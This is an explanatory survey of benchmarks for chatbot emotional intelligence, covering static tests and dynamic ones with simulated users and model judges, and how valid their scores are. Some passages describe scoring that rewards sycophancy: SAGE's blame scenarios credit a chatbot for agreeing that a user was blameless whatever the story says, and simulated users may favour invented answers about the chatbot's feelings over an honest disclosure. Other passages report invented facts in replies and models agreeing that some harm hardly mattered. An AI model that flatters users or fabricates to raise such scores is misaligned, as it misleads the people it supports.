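# Testing the emotional intelligence of chatbots in changing conversations: simulated users, model judges and the validity of the scores

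## What emotional intelligence means in a chatbot and how it was first tested

Emotional intelligence is the ability to perceive, use, understand and manage emotions in oneself and others. Psychologists developed the concept to describe differences between people. Researchers now also apply it to chatbots, because people use them for companionship and support as well as information, and a clumsy answer can harm someone in distress.

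A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to produce fitting continuations of the text it receives. Researchers compare language models with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed rule for turning answers into scores. The early benchmarks of emotional intelligence were static tests, in which every model got the same text and could not influence what came next. Researchers have since built dynamic benchmarks, in which later turns of a conversation depend on what the model under test said earlier. In these benchmarks, other language models act as simulated users, which play the person talking to the model under test, and as judges, which score or compare the replies.

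### The four branches

Peter Salovey and John Mayer proposed emotional intelligence as a mental ability in 1990 and divided it into four branches in 1997. Mayer, Caruso and Salovey (2016), in *The Ability Model of Emotional Intelligence*, restated and extended the scheme:

- Perceiving emotion means reading it in faces, voices, language and one's own body, and noticing when a display of feeling is false.
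- Using emotion means letting feelings help thought. Someone who knows that sadness suits detailed work and happiness suits creative work can plan the day accordingly.
- Understanding emotion covers naming feelings, knowing what causes them, recognising mixtures, and forecasting how a person will feel later or under other conditions.
- Managing emotion means judging which strategies will maintain, reduce or intensify a feeling, and using them on oneself or on someone else to reach a desired outcome.

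The four branches are divisions of the subject matter, not four separate abilities. Studies of the standard test based on the model have found between one and three underlying abilities, and Mayer and colleagues concede that none of these is a distinct ability to use emotions. They keep the branch on using emotions because they think it belongs to the topic. That branch fits a chatbot least well, since it assumes moods that help or hinder one's own thinking.

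For testing, the important difference is between managing emotions and the other three abilities. A model can read a page of dialogue and say what a character feels, why she feels it, or how her mood bears on a decision she has to make. An examiner can check each answer against a key, because the dialogue stays the same whatever the model answers. Managing the character's emotion means changing it, so how she feels afterwards depends on the model's reply. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this a "state-changing problem" and give it as their reason for moving from fixed texts to conversations in *EIBench*, a dynamic benchmark.

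Fixed tests of emotion management describe a situation and list possible actions, and the test-taker picks the best one. They measure knowledge of how to manage emotions, which may not carry over into managing them. Mayer and colleagues likewise argue that, in people, intelligence tests capture potential better than everyday performance and predict any single behaviour poorly.

### Feeling empathy and expressing it

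In everyday talk, people use "emotional intelligence" and "empathy" interchangeably, and "empathy" itself has at least two meanings. Trait empathy is a lasting disposition to understand and share what others feel, which psychologists usually measure by questionnaire. Empathic communication is language that acknowledges a person's feelings and makes the person feel understood, whatever the speaker feels. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) deliberately studied only the communication. Anyone can inspect the words a language model produces, but whether it has the trait depends on what words like "understand" mean, which is disputed.

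In humans too, self-reported empathy can be nearly unrelated to how well someone comforts another person. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people comforted a language model that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. A judge then scored the participants on six habits, including validating feelings (good) and giving unsolicited advice (bad). Scores on two questionnaires of trait empathy accounted for between 0 and 0.4 percent of the variation in the judged performance. Participants also misjudged their own conduct. After their conversations, 87 percent reported having shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while the judge put the figure at 9 percent.

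That finding depends on the judge's scores being valid, so the researchers compared them with human preferences. They measured the agreement using correlation, a statistic that recurs throughout this field. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no linear relation. A rank correlation does the same for two orderings and ignores the size of the gaps. The researchers had 150 other people repeatedly choose the more empathic of two conversations. The ranking from those choices had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the judge's scores.

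A single reply illustrates the differences between these notions. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented across perception, cognition, and interaction*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example of a template answer. Someone writes that the cat they have raised for three years has gone missing, and the chatbot says that it is sorry and that they must be very upset. The chatbot has perceived the emotion correctly and, by naming it, has made the outward move of empathic communication. But the same sentence would suit a lost wallet, and the owner may well find it hollow. The words are not evidence for or against trait empathy. The exchange does not show whether the reply managed the owner's distress, because the owner has not answered yet.

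Lv and colleagues found the same split across whole models. They wrote 480 test items in Chinese and English and gave them to nine models from 2025. Some items had a correct answer, such as which emotion a character was hiding. Others called for a free reply to someone in distress, and the researchers ranked these replies by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5 came second on the questions with correct answers in both languages, but its free replies came last in Chinese and eighth in English. Kimi-K2 wrote the best-ranked English replies, although it got only 47 percent of the English questions right, compared with 54 percent for GPT-5. Ranking the models by their question scores would therefore have given the wrong order for their replies. GPT-5's English replies were uneven, placing second on regulating the person's emotion and last on sounding natural.

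### EQ-Bench and its correlation with general knowledge

The first static tests for language models used questions with an answer key. *EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023), one of the best known, was built from 60 short dialogues written by GPT-4, each showing a scene of conflict or tension. After reading a dialogue, the model being tested rated how strongly a character would feel each of four emotions, from 0 to 10. Paech chose the emotions so that some were plainly wrong, some were obvious, and some required careful reading.

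Each question is scored by how closely the model's ratings of a character's emotions match an answer key. In one dialogue, a woman accuses Brandon, a critic, of cutting up art like a corpse. If a model rates him 6 for offended, 0 for empathetic, 7 for confident and 7 for dismissive, the ratings are scaled to add up to 10, giving 3, 0, 3.5 and 3.5. The answer key has 1, 0, 4 and 5. The differences are 2, 0, 0.5 and 1.5, and subtracting their total of 4 from 10 gives a score of 6 for the question. Because of the scaling, only the relative strength of the emotions counts. On the final scale, 100 means perfect agreement with the key and 0 is what random answers earn. GPT-4 scored highest, at 62.52, and Curie, an early OpenAI model, got 9.28.

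A test like this should be both reliable and valid. Reliability is how far repeated or independent measurements agree. EQ-Bench did well on this standard, as scores typically varied by about 3 percent when Paech ran the same model several times. Validity is how far a score measures what it is said to measure. A test must be reliable to be valid, but as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in model evaluation, points out, a benchmark can return the same score every time and still miss much of its subject. Validity gets too little attention. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself.

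The doubt about EQ-Bench comes from its strong correlation with MMLU, a test of some 14,000 multiple-choice questions across many fields of knowledge. Paech reported this correlation as a strength. It was 0.97 across the sixteen or so models for which the paper lists both results, so a model's MMLU score accounted for about 94 percent (0.97 squared) of the variation in its EQ-Bench score. Someone could therefore have predicted a model's supposed emotional understanding almost exactly from how well it answered exam questions.

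Paech welcomed this result. He argued that language models have similar designs and train on similar text, so their abilities should rise together, and a short test of emotional understanding could stand in for a long test of general intelligence. That may be right about the models of 2023, which ranged from small open ones to GPT-4. Over such a range, almost any test that rewards careful reading will rank the models in roughly the same order. But the result also raises doubt about whether EQ-Bench measures emotional understanding in particular. Psychologists expect a test's scores to agree with those of other tests of the same subject, and to correlate less with scores on different subjects. EQ-Bench scores closely tracked MMLU scores, but correlated only weakly with scores on SECEU, an earlier test of emotional understanding with nearly the same question format.

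Paech blamed SECEU for the mismatch, with some justification. Its answer key was the average of a crowd's answers, and it had placed Curie, a weak model, above the human average. EQ-Bench's key had a different weakness, since Paech set the answers himself and never gave the test to a group of people for comparison. He also expected a ceiling effect, with scores bunching up as models approached the limit of his skill at writing questions. None of this proves that EQ-Bench was really measuring general ability, since a model's two scores could reflect real competence in both areas. But the correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations, and a test presented as a measure of emotional intelligence should be able to.

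### Six models take five human tests

Later static tests were meant to be broader. For *EmoBench*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote 400 questions by hand, in English and Chinese, on both understanding emotions and applying that understanding. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) instead used tests that psychologists had already developed for people. In December 2024 and January 2025, they gave five such tests to six models, ten times each. The models were ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, all long since superseded.

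| Test | What the test-taker does | Six models, average | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Choose the most effective action for someone in an upsetting situation | 78% | 52% |
| STEU | Pick the emotion a person most likely feels, or its likely cause | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Name the two emotions mixed together in a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| GECo Regulation | Choose helpful thoughts when upset at work | 86% | 56% |
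| GECo Management | Choose how to handle another person's emotion at work | 75% | 45% |

Across all five tests, the models averaged 81 percent and the humans 56 percent. The weakest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 76 percent. The human scores come from the samples psychologists originally used to validate the tests, which were mostly university students and staff and in one case online workers. These people were not experts in emotion, and they did not take the tests alongside the models.

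Some of the questions and answers had been public for years, so the models may have been trained on them. Memorization probably does not explain the whole gap, because the items of GECo Regulation are under copyright and the models led by 30 points on that test, as much as on any other. Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, and the 467 people who took both versions found them equally difficult on average.

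The objection to EQ-Bench applies much less to these tests, at least when people take them. In the human samples, the original tests correlated only 0.24 with a vocabulary test. The comparison with 0.97 is loose, because people differ from one another far less than Curie differs from GPT-4, and short tests give noisy scores that lower correlations. Still, the low correlation shows that, in humans, the tests measure something besides vocabulary. The study did not set out to test whether this is also true in language models.

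Three of the five tests concern managing emotions, which makes the result look stronger than it is. In one item from GECo Management, a colleague bursts into tears as he tells you that he has been dismissed and that you will take over his projects. You have a meeting in ten minutes. The options include listening until he has calmed down a little, at the risk of being late, and telling him that the meeting is too important to miss. The correct answer comes from a theory of conflict management. A model gets the mark by picking the best option from a list, without having to think of it, put it into words or handle a reply from the colleague.

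Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations are more ambiguous than their vignettes, and that much of the research relies on replies to single prompts. This limitation matters most when a model misreads someone's emotions. Lv and colleagues describe a test item in which a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without offering anything concrete. The junior asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models labelled the junior's feeling as grievance, a kind of hurt, but the correct answer was dissatisfaction, which is closer to restrained defiance.

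In a static test, that mistake loses one mark, and the next item starts afresh with new characters. In a conversation, a chatbot that thought the junior was hurt would start consoling someone who is annoyed. The junior might then grow curt, or say outright that they weren't looking for sympathy. Two models that gave the same wrong answer on the static test, and so got the same score, could respond differently at this point. One might notice and change course, as a good listener would, while the other consoled harder. To tell them apart, a test needs someone to reply to the model. In the benchmark that Zhu and colleagues built, a second language model does this.

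## Scenarios that change with the conversation

Benchmarks differ widely in how much a chatbot's replies can change what the user says next, so a test can run over many turns and still be static. In an invented example, Maya tells a chatbot that her oldest friend, Jonas, has not answered her messages for three weeks. The chatbot replies clumsily that people drift apart and that she could join a club to meet someone new.

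### One clumsy reply in five designs

If the user's turns are prewritten, the test is still static, even though it has several turns. Maya writes that she keeps checking her phone, and she would have written the same after a kinder reply. The remark about the club stays in the transcript and may affect the chatbot's later answers, but it can't affect Maya's messages.

In a fixed emotional escalation, a language model writes the simulated user's messages, but the turn number determines the user's feelings. Maya is unsure at the start, bitter by the third turn and openly hostile by the fourth. After the clumsy reply, she may throw the remark about the club back at the chatbot. A kinder reply would have changed what she complained about, but she would still have been bitter by the third turn.

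Some benchmarks introduce events partway through the conversation. At turn six, for example, Maya might come across a photo of Jonas at a party with their other friends. She finds it regardless of how the chatbot has replied, but if a clumsy reply has brushed her off, that affects her state of mind when she sees the photo and perhaps whether she mentions it at all.

A simulated user who reacts freely has a character and a situation but no preset schedule of changes. Maya may turn curt after the remark about the club, or end the conversation. If the chatbot had asked how she and Jonas last parted, she might have admitted that she said something cruel to him. The chatbot's replies therefore affect both how Maya feels and what the chatbot learns. The benchmarks SAGE and EIBench both use simulated users of this kind.

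The most elaborate design adds a director, a separate model that follows the conversation and steers it. If Maya has gone quiet, the director can have her bring up the quarrel, which gives the chatbot another chance to respond well, or it can end a conversation that isn't progressing. A clumsy reply then changes both Maya's reaction and the instructions for her next message.

Benchmark builders often combine these designs. *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), for example, combines a director with a user that reacts freely. It credits SOTOPIA (2024) with moving evaluation from single replies to role-played conversations in which the participants have social goals.

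### Escalation on a timetable

In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adopted a timetable because personas alone had not worked. A persona is a written profile of the user the simulator plays. Theirs had six entries, including the user's emotional vocabulary, attitude to the chatbot and underlying goal, such as easing guilt. In pilot runs, some simulated users with only a persona turned hostile at once, and others stayed flat to the end.

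To decide how the user behaves, the simulator divides the current turn number by the total number of turns and looks up which of five equal stages the result falls into. In a six-turn conversation, the user raises a morally awkward situation at turn one, starts to judge and to disown responsibility at turn two, shows blame or disdain at turn three, and challenges the chatbot directly at turn four. In the last two turns, the user wearily restates a settled position. Most scenarios concern wrongdoing rather than ordinary distress. For example, one user argues that a single vase doesn't matter because shops are rich.

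Deng and colleagues ran 298 scenarios on five models, with and without the timetable, for a total of 2,980 conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked each conversation for breakdowns, such as repeating a refusal word for word or agreeing that some harm hardly mattered. With the timetable, the share of conversations containing a breakdown rose from 64 to 77 percent for GPT-4o and from 79 to 91 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The other three models were already above 90 percent without it, so their rates could not rise much. All five models were old by 2026, so the rates are weak evidence about current chatbots, and the comparison between the two conditions is more useful.

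To check that the timetable worked, the researchers ran an emotion classifier over the simulated users' messages. Anger and disgust peaked around turns three and four and then gave way to a neutral tone, while users with only a persona barely changed. This shows that the simulator followed its instructions, but not whether real people escalate on such a schedule.

Breakdowns increased most in the harmless scenarios, from 84 to 93 percent. Deng and colleagues infer that escalation causes many failures whatever the subject. But under the timetable, simulated users in these scenarios also show disdain and justify inaction, so the scenarios don't stay harmless for long, and this could explain the increase instead. Because the users' anger follows a schedule, the test can show whether a chatbot stays steady under pressure, but it can show little about whether the chatbot can calm anyone down.

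### Hidden events and the mood that follows

ETrajEval gives the chatbot more room to affect how the conversation goes. Its 328 emotional contexts, described in *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (Tan, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), cover troubles at work, in relationships, with oneself and in life in general. Another 1,152 disturbance events make matters worse. GPT-4o plays the user and reacts freely, but is given an event at a preset turn. The chatbot is not shown the event and has to infer from the user's next message that something has happened.

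In one scenario, the user is an employee whose new colleague spreads rumours and steals credit. At turn 11 the boss takes the user off a core project and gives the work to that colleague. At turn 21 the boss criticises the user's report in an email to the whole team, over figures the colleague had supplied. At turn 31 the user sees a photo of everyone else on the team having a tea break. The chatbot is instructed to act as a therapist and follow a particular strategy, in this case helping the user find small things to change. Its score therefore depends partly on how well it follows that strategy.

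After each turn, a smaller model estimates the user's mood on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Tan and colleagues turn the resulting curve into three measures:

- The baseline emotional level is the average mood over the conversation.
- Emotional trajectory volatility gives extra credit for lifting someone from a low point. Each change in mood is multiplied by 1 minus the previous mood, and the results are averaged. A rise from 0.2 to 0.5 counts 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, while an equal rise from 0.6 to 0.9 counts only 0.12.
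- The emotional centroid consists of two averages, the mood before a reply and the mood after it.

Mood swings alone can raise the volatility measure, although Tan and colleagues read a high value as fast and stable improvement. If the user's mood rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and drops back, the rise adds 0.24 and the fall subtracts 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The chatbot gains 0.09 even though the user feels as bad as before. The centroid adds less than it seems to, because the gap between its two averages is the total change in mood divided by the number of turns.

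The test covered 18 models in 118 of the contexts, with 40 turns per conversation and no, one or three events. In English, Kimi-K2 had the highest average user mood, at 49.0 out of 100, followed by ChatGPT-4o at 48.9. Mistral-3.2-24B came last at 33.9. Models built for role-play did no better than general ones. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 46.6, higher than o3 (44.0) and Claude Opus 4 (41.4), which were among the leading models of the time.

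All but one of the models scored higher in English than in Chinese, and Tan and colleagues conclude that models give better support in English. The mood estimates make this hard to confirm. On conversations that people had labelled, the estimator was right about 90 percent of the time in English but only 75 percent in Chinese, even though the researchers had removed the neutral and disputed cases. The estimator also uses guesses about the user's previous mood, taken from a preset curve that moves from negative towards neutral as the conversation goes on, so some recovery is built in whatever the chatbot has said. This applies equally to every model, but it may obscure the differences between them.

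### A director and an empathy deficit

The average mood in ETrajEval counts every improvement equally, whatever the person needed. In EMPA, Zhang and colleagues try to measure whether a reply met that need. They used a language model to turn material from real conversations into more than 1,000 scenarios. Each has a detailed profile of the user, covering their past experiences, the kind of support they want and how easily they accept it. One user has quit her job to study for an entrance exam. Slogans about hard work irritate her, and she wants someone to understand why she took the risk.

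Before the conversation starts, a judge reads the profile and rates nine features, such as how deeply the person hides their feelings, from 0 to 3. A fixed table converts the ratings into an "empathy deficit" with three parts: the need to be understood, to have one's feelings shared, and to receive affirmation that makes action possible. Suppose Maya's deficits are 6, 18 and 9. On three perpendicular axes, they put her 21 units from zero, the point of balance (the square root of 36 + 324 + 81). Ideally, a reply moves her straight back towards zero, so the axes get weights of 6/21, 18/21 and 9/21, or roughly 0.29, 0.86 and 0.43.

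During the conversation, the judge marks progress and regression separately on each axis and has to quote the words that justify each mark. Ordinary progress earns 1 point and a deep shift earns 3, while regression loses between 2 and 5. The points are multiplied by the weights and added up to give the "effective work" of the reply. If the chatbot recognises Maya's unspoken fear that the silence is her fault, it might earn 3 points for sharing her feelings, or about 2.6 after weighting. A brilliant new explanation of Jonas's behaviour could also earn 3 points for understanding, but only 0.9 after weighting. The remark about the club might lose 2 points on each of these two axes and gain 1 for a practical step, for a weighted total of about −1.9.

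The judge's marks update the deficit and go to the director, which can release one of the user's memories, adjust the user's strategy or pace, or stop the conversation. To count as a success, a conversation must pass a minimum of total effective work. In addition, either the deficit must end close to zero or the replies must stay well aimed throughout, even if the user is still in distress. The second route is meant for people whose distress no single conversation could resolve.

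The main comparison used 30 scenarios, half of them with users who are slow to accept empathy. The overall score combines outcome, efficiency and stability, and it can exceed 100. Claude 4.6 Opus came first of the 16 models listed, with 107.2, followed by Gemini 3 Pro Preview (99.8) and GPT-5.2 Pro (97.6). GPT-4o scored 33.7. Several models in the middle of the ranking rarely did harm but kept validating the person's feelings without helping them make progress.

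Zhang and colleagues also checked whether EMPA's score depends on the user's needs rather than on warm wording. They kept 251 replies unchanged but altered the user's priorities so that the replies should no longer suit the user. The score fell in 72.5 percent of cases, though the median drop was only 0.17. In another test, they replaced 98 replies with platitudes, slogans or psychological jargon. EMPA's score fell in 82 percent of these cases, by 4.4 points on average, while a simpler judge score without the directional weights went up. Warm phrases are therefore less likely to raise EMPA's score than the simpler one, at least when they are of the kinds the researchers wrote.

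The paper's conclusions about particular types of user are less secure. It reports how each model does with guarded users whose main need is emotional, but if the 30 scenarios were split evenly, only about five would be of that type. Because the director acts on the judge's marks, a mistake by the judge can also change the course of the conversation as well as the score.

### Do two models still sit the same test?

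Once the conversation depends on the model, it becomes less clear what a difference in scores means. The objection runs as follows:

1. A fair comparison gives both models the same test.
2. In a dynamic benchmark, the user's messages depend on the model's earlier replies.
3. Different models write different replies.
4. After the opening, the two models therefore answer different messages, and some messages are harder to answer well than others.
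5. So a gap between their scores may come from the messages rather than from the models.

Whether scores from a dynamic benchmark are comparable depends on what counts as the same test. Two chess players who each face the same opponent soon have different positions, but their results still help show who plays better because the opponent and the rules are the same. A dynamic benchmark can likewise keep the simulator and its instructions the same. If Maya has become harder to talk to after the remark about the club, the chatbot caused that, and a test of managing emotions should count it.

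This answers the objection only where the difficulty comes from the quality of the replies. It can also come from chance, because simulators usually vary their wording from run to run, and Maya may mention the quarrel early in one run and never in another. A simulator may also respond to things that have little to do with support, such as the length of a reply or a familiar style. Averaging over many runs reduces chance differences but not the effect of a steady preference for one style.

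Evaluators usually run many scenarios to reduce the effect of chance. If a chatbot succeeds in 80 of 100 conversations, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so another that succeeds in 85 may not be better. Halving the error takes four times as many conversations. Adding more scenarios of one kind also doesn't show whether a ranking holds for other kinds.

Repeated runs of the same scenario would show how much a score depends on chance in a single conversation, but most of the designs above don't include them. Deng and colleagues' 2,980 conversations equal 298 scenarios times five models times two conditions, so each combination ran once. That is enough to estimate an average score, but not to tell whether a low score came from a hard scenario or an unlucky conversation.

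Fixing a scenario's hidden facts stops the simulator from inventing different ones in each run. Otherwise it might decide in one run that Jonas is in hospital and in another that he is angry, and the two call for different replies. *TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fixes some of these facts. It tests chatbots that can look things up while giving support, for instance on a map or in the news. Each of its 81 scenarios sets the user's local time, location and type of surroundings, and searches for weather or news return results for that time rather than for the day of the test. The simulated user reacts freely, but a separate checker looks for invented facts in the chatbot's replies and prompts the user to express doubt when it finds one.

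Eight of nine models scored higher for support with the tools switched on. The share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's factual content that was made up fell from 65 to 21 percent. The fixed facts make such comparisons fairer because every chatbot could have found out the same things, but they don't determine when a fact comes up or whether the chatbot ever asks about it.

Shared starting states are easy to provide but guarantee the least comparability. In *Enjoy Your Talk*, which introduces EYT-Bench, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) give every model the same stored user profile, topic, first emotion, opening message and goal. Only the first exchange is then strictly comparable. A tester could instead start every model partway through the same conversation, but each model would then inherit replies it might never have written.

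Together, these measures make a dynamic benchmark a reasonable way to compare chatbots' average performance with a particular simulator, but none of them removes the simulator's biases. A ranking that stayed the same with a different simulator would be much stronger evidence.

### Turn limits and stopping rules

The rule for ending a conversation can change a score even if every reply stays the same. Suppose a user's mood is 0.2 for the first four turns and 0.8 from the fifth. If the test stops after six turns, the average mood is 0.4. If it runs for 40 turns, the average is 0.74. A long test of fixed length gives a chatbot more credit for an early recovery but also more chances to make the user's mood worse again.

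| Benchmark | Scenarios run | Models | When a conversation ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETrajEval, Tan and colleagues | 118 | 18 | After 40 turns |
| Breakdowns study, Deng and colleagues | 298 | 5 | After a set number of turns |
| EMPA, Zhang and colleagues | 30 | 16 | On success, failure, the director's decision or the turn limit |
| TEA-Bench, Sui and colleagues | 81 | 9 | When the simulated user ends it, or after 15 turns |
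| EYT-Bench, Gong and colleagues | 200 | 17 | After two "achieved" reports in a row, or 10 turns |

In EYT-Bench, the simulated user reports after each reply whether it has reached its goal, and the conversation ends after two consecutive reports of "achieved". The first two turns each carry a tenth of the weight in the score, and the remaining turns share the other eight tenths equally. All turns therefore count equally in a ten-turn conversation, but in a four-turn conversation the last two carry 80 percent of the weight. Because later turns scored higher for empathy than early ones in 16 of the 17 models, ending early can raise a model's score.

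A simulated user that decides when to stop the conversation should not also decide whether the chatbot succeeded, because an agreeable simulator would report success too easily. Gong and colleagues use the simulated user's reports only to end the conversation. A separate judge marks each reply, then reads the whole transcript and decides whether the chatbot helped the user reach the goal.

The 3,400 conversations used two sets of user profiles. When the profiles were demographic data sheets, 16 of the 17 models reached the goal at least 95 percent of the time. When they were paragraphs distilled from long conversations with assistants, the rates ranged from 52.5 percent for GPT-5.5 to 90 percent for Gemma-4-31B with reasoning switched on. Whether the benchmark showed clear differences between the models therefore depended largely on the form of the profile.

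The design calls for a user, a chatbot and a judge from different model families, but Gemini 3.1 Pro played the user, served as the main judge and was also one of the models tested. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the user and the judge shared a model, and they had DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge a few dozen of the conversations again. Its verdicts on whether users would be satisfied with the outcome were nearly the same as Gemini's. Its empathy scores were on average 11 points lower out of 100, but the change ranged from a fall of 61 points for one model to a rise of 31 for another. Gong and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the models holds under a different judge, but the check is too small to show this because the shifts were so uneven and it covered only a handful of conversations per model.

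## A simulated user that reports how it feels

In EYT-Bench, the simulated user's reports only decide when the conversation ends. SAGE, presented in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), uses such reports to score the chatbot. After every reply, the simulated user updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 for how it feels, and the chatbot's mark is the final value. The paper also ranks 18 models. The researchers work at Tencent and are a different team from the one behind EMPA. Although the simulated user is called "sentient", it is a language model that writes down a number because it is instructed to.

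### A person written in advance

Each simulated user has a persona, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. The persona is built from three character traits, three sentences the person might say to friends, and an age, all drawn at random. A language model expands these into a profile with a name, job, habits, hobbies and manner of speaking. In a sample from the SAGE prompts, the model turns some casual remarks about exercise and the traits extrovert, casual and impatient into a profile of Li Jiajun, a 28-year-old vocal teacher who works out every day and reads popular online novels because he has no patience for the classics. For support conversations, the pool of traits also includes anger, suspicion and anxiety.

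To write the background, the model receives a theme and a hidden intention, again drawn from lists. It describes what caused the trouble, what happened when, what the user thought and felt at each step, and which solutions have already failed. Every user has the same goal, a heart-to-heart talk. The hidden intention is what the user wants from that talk. Users may hint at it but must not reveal it, so the chatbot has to work it out.

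Each of the 100 scenarios gives the simulated user one of eight hidden intentions, and each intention appears in 11 to 15 scenarios. Some users want attentive listening, deep empathy or sincere praise for something specific they did. Others want advice that would solve their problem, or an explanation of why other people acted as they did. In 11 scenarios, the users believe they did nothing wrong and want the chatbot to agree.

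Before the conversation starts, the model also writes rules for which kinds of reply will raise or lower the person's mood, and how the person talks when the mood is high, normal or low. If Maya's hidden intention is to have someone listen, her rules might be that a patient question raises her mood and a quick fix lowers it. The rules keep Maya the same for every chatbot, but they also determine in advance what counts as good support. In the 11 scenarios about blame, a chatbot does better by agreeing that the user was blameless, whether or not the story supports that.

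The scenarios are in Chinese. Some of the simulated users are much harder to please than others. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reused the benchmark and reported separate results for avoidant, passive and negative users. With a simple prompt, Qwen3-235B averaged 74 with avoidant users and 72 with passive ones, but only 50 with negative users, who tend to reject help and criticise the replies.

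### Feeling first, then replying

Each turn has two steps. In the first, the simulated user works out how the chatbot's latest reply has changed its feelings:

(eₜ, hₜ) = f_emo(S, cₜ₋₁, eₜ₋₁)

Here S is the simulated user, including all four parts of its description and the language model that plays it. The conversation so far is cₜ₋₁, and eₜ₋₁ is the previous emotion score. The function f_emo is a prompt that takes the language model through a series of questions: what the chatbot is trying to say, whether that fits the person's goal and hidden intention, what goes through the person's mind, and how they feel about the reply. The answers are the inner thoughts hₜ. The model then outputs a change of between −10 and +10 to the previous score, which gives the new score eₜ.

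In the second step, the simulated user composes its message from the new state:

(aₜ, kₜ) = f_reply(S, cₜ₋₁, eₜ, hₜ)

The message is aₜ, and kₜ is a second set of thoughts about what to say and in what tone. The score comes before the message because the message has to fit the feeling. If the model wrote the message first, it could choose a score to justify what the simulated user had just said.

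The second prompt includes only the band that the emotion score falls in. From 70 to 99 the user responds positively, from 40 to 69 neutrally, and from 10 to 39 negatively. At 100 the user thanks the chatbot and says goodbye, and below 10 the user ends the conversation. In the conversations printed in the SAGE paper's appendix, users start at 40, so a chatbot needs at least six perfect replies to reach 100, while four of the worst possible replies end the conversation in failure. Xu and colleagues give a limit of ten turns.

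Suppose Maya starts at 40 and the chatbot makes its clumsy remark about joining a club. She notes in her thoughts that it wants to replace Jonas rather than hear about him, and she loses 8 points. At 32 she is in the negative band, so her next message is curt. The chatbot apologises for rushing her and asks what the three weeks have been like. She gains 7 points, but at 39 she is still in the negative band and answers warily. When the chatbot picks up on how often she checks her phone, she gains 9 and reaches 48. Back in the neutral band, she mentions that she and Jonas parted badly. To reach 100, she would need to gain an average of more than 7 points per turn over the seven remaining turns.

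The first reply is unusually important because the simulated user starts at 40, the bottom of the neutral band. Losing one point makes the user negative, while becoming positive requires gaining 30.

Zhang and colleagues give a real example of this branching. A user who has been going to many events says that something always feels missing, and asks whether the chatbot has ever felt that way. The score starts at 40 and rises to 50 after a short reply from GPT-4o-Latest, which says it understands and invites the user to look for the missing piece together. With o3, which replies with a long list of possible "gaps" and exercises, the score rises to 45. It falls to 35 after DeepSeek-R1's reply and to 30 after Gemini 2.5 Pro's. At that point, the user tells only o3 about a blind date who hardly reacted to his achievements.

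Gemini was the only one of the four to say that it was an AI and didn't attend events, and its score dropped the most. A single exchange can't show whether honesty caused the drop, since the reply was also long and compared loneliness to a missing link in a knowledge base. But users who ask a chatbot about its own feelings may well reward a made-up answer.

The prompt defines the emotion score as a mix of mood and involvement, which reflects whether the person is enjoying the conversation, so the score is closer to a rating of the conversation than to a measure of distress. For example, Maya could finish with a score of 100 without feeling any better about Jonas.

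### The leaderboard of spring 2025

For the leaderboard, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in all 100 scenarios with each of the 18 models. The chatbots had short instructions to be an emotionally intelligent conversational partner that makes users comfortable or happy, or gives them the help they need. Average final scores ranged from 19.1 for Qwen2.5-72B to 79.9 for GPT-4o-Latest, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in March 2025. The table compares the results of eight models with their ranks at the time on Arena, a general leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbots' replies.

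| Model | SAGE score | Ended at 100 | Ended below 10 | Arena rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Latest | 79.9 | 51 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.2 | 35 | 13 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 65.9 | 35 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.9 | 34 | 25 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7, with reasoning | 61.3 | 23 | 19 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 37.6 | 5 | 39 | 18 |
| o1 | 29.0 | 5 | 51 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.1 | 4 | 70 | 56 |

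Small gaps between these scores could easily be due to chance. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 100 conversations, 34 ended at the top of the scale and 25 near the bottom. Scores this spread out have a standard deviation of at least 34 points, so the average has a standard error of more than 3 points. Four models scored between 62.3 and 62.9 and are effectively tied. But the gap between the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, at 31.8, and its successor from March 2025 is far too large to be due to chance.

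Longer replies did not earn higher scores. GPT-4o-Latest used about 3,300 tokens (pieces of words) per conversation, compared with 13,300 for o3, which scored 62.7. Zhang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3 label the support strategies in each reply, then looked at how the emotion score changed. Most models did well when they praised or affirmed the user but struggled when they offered solutions.

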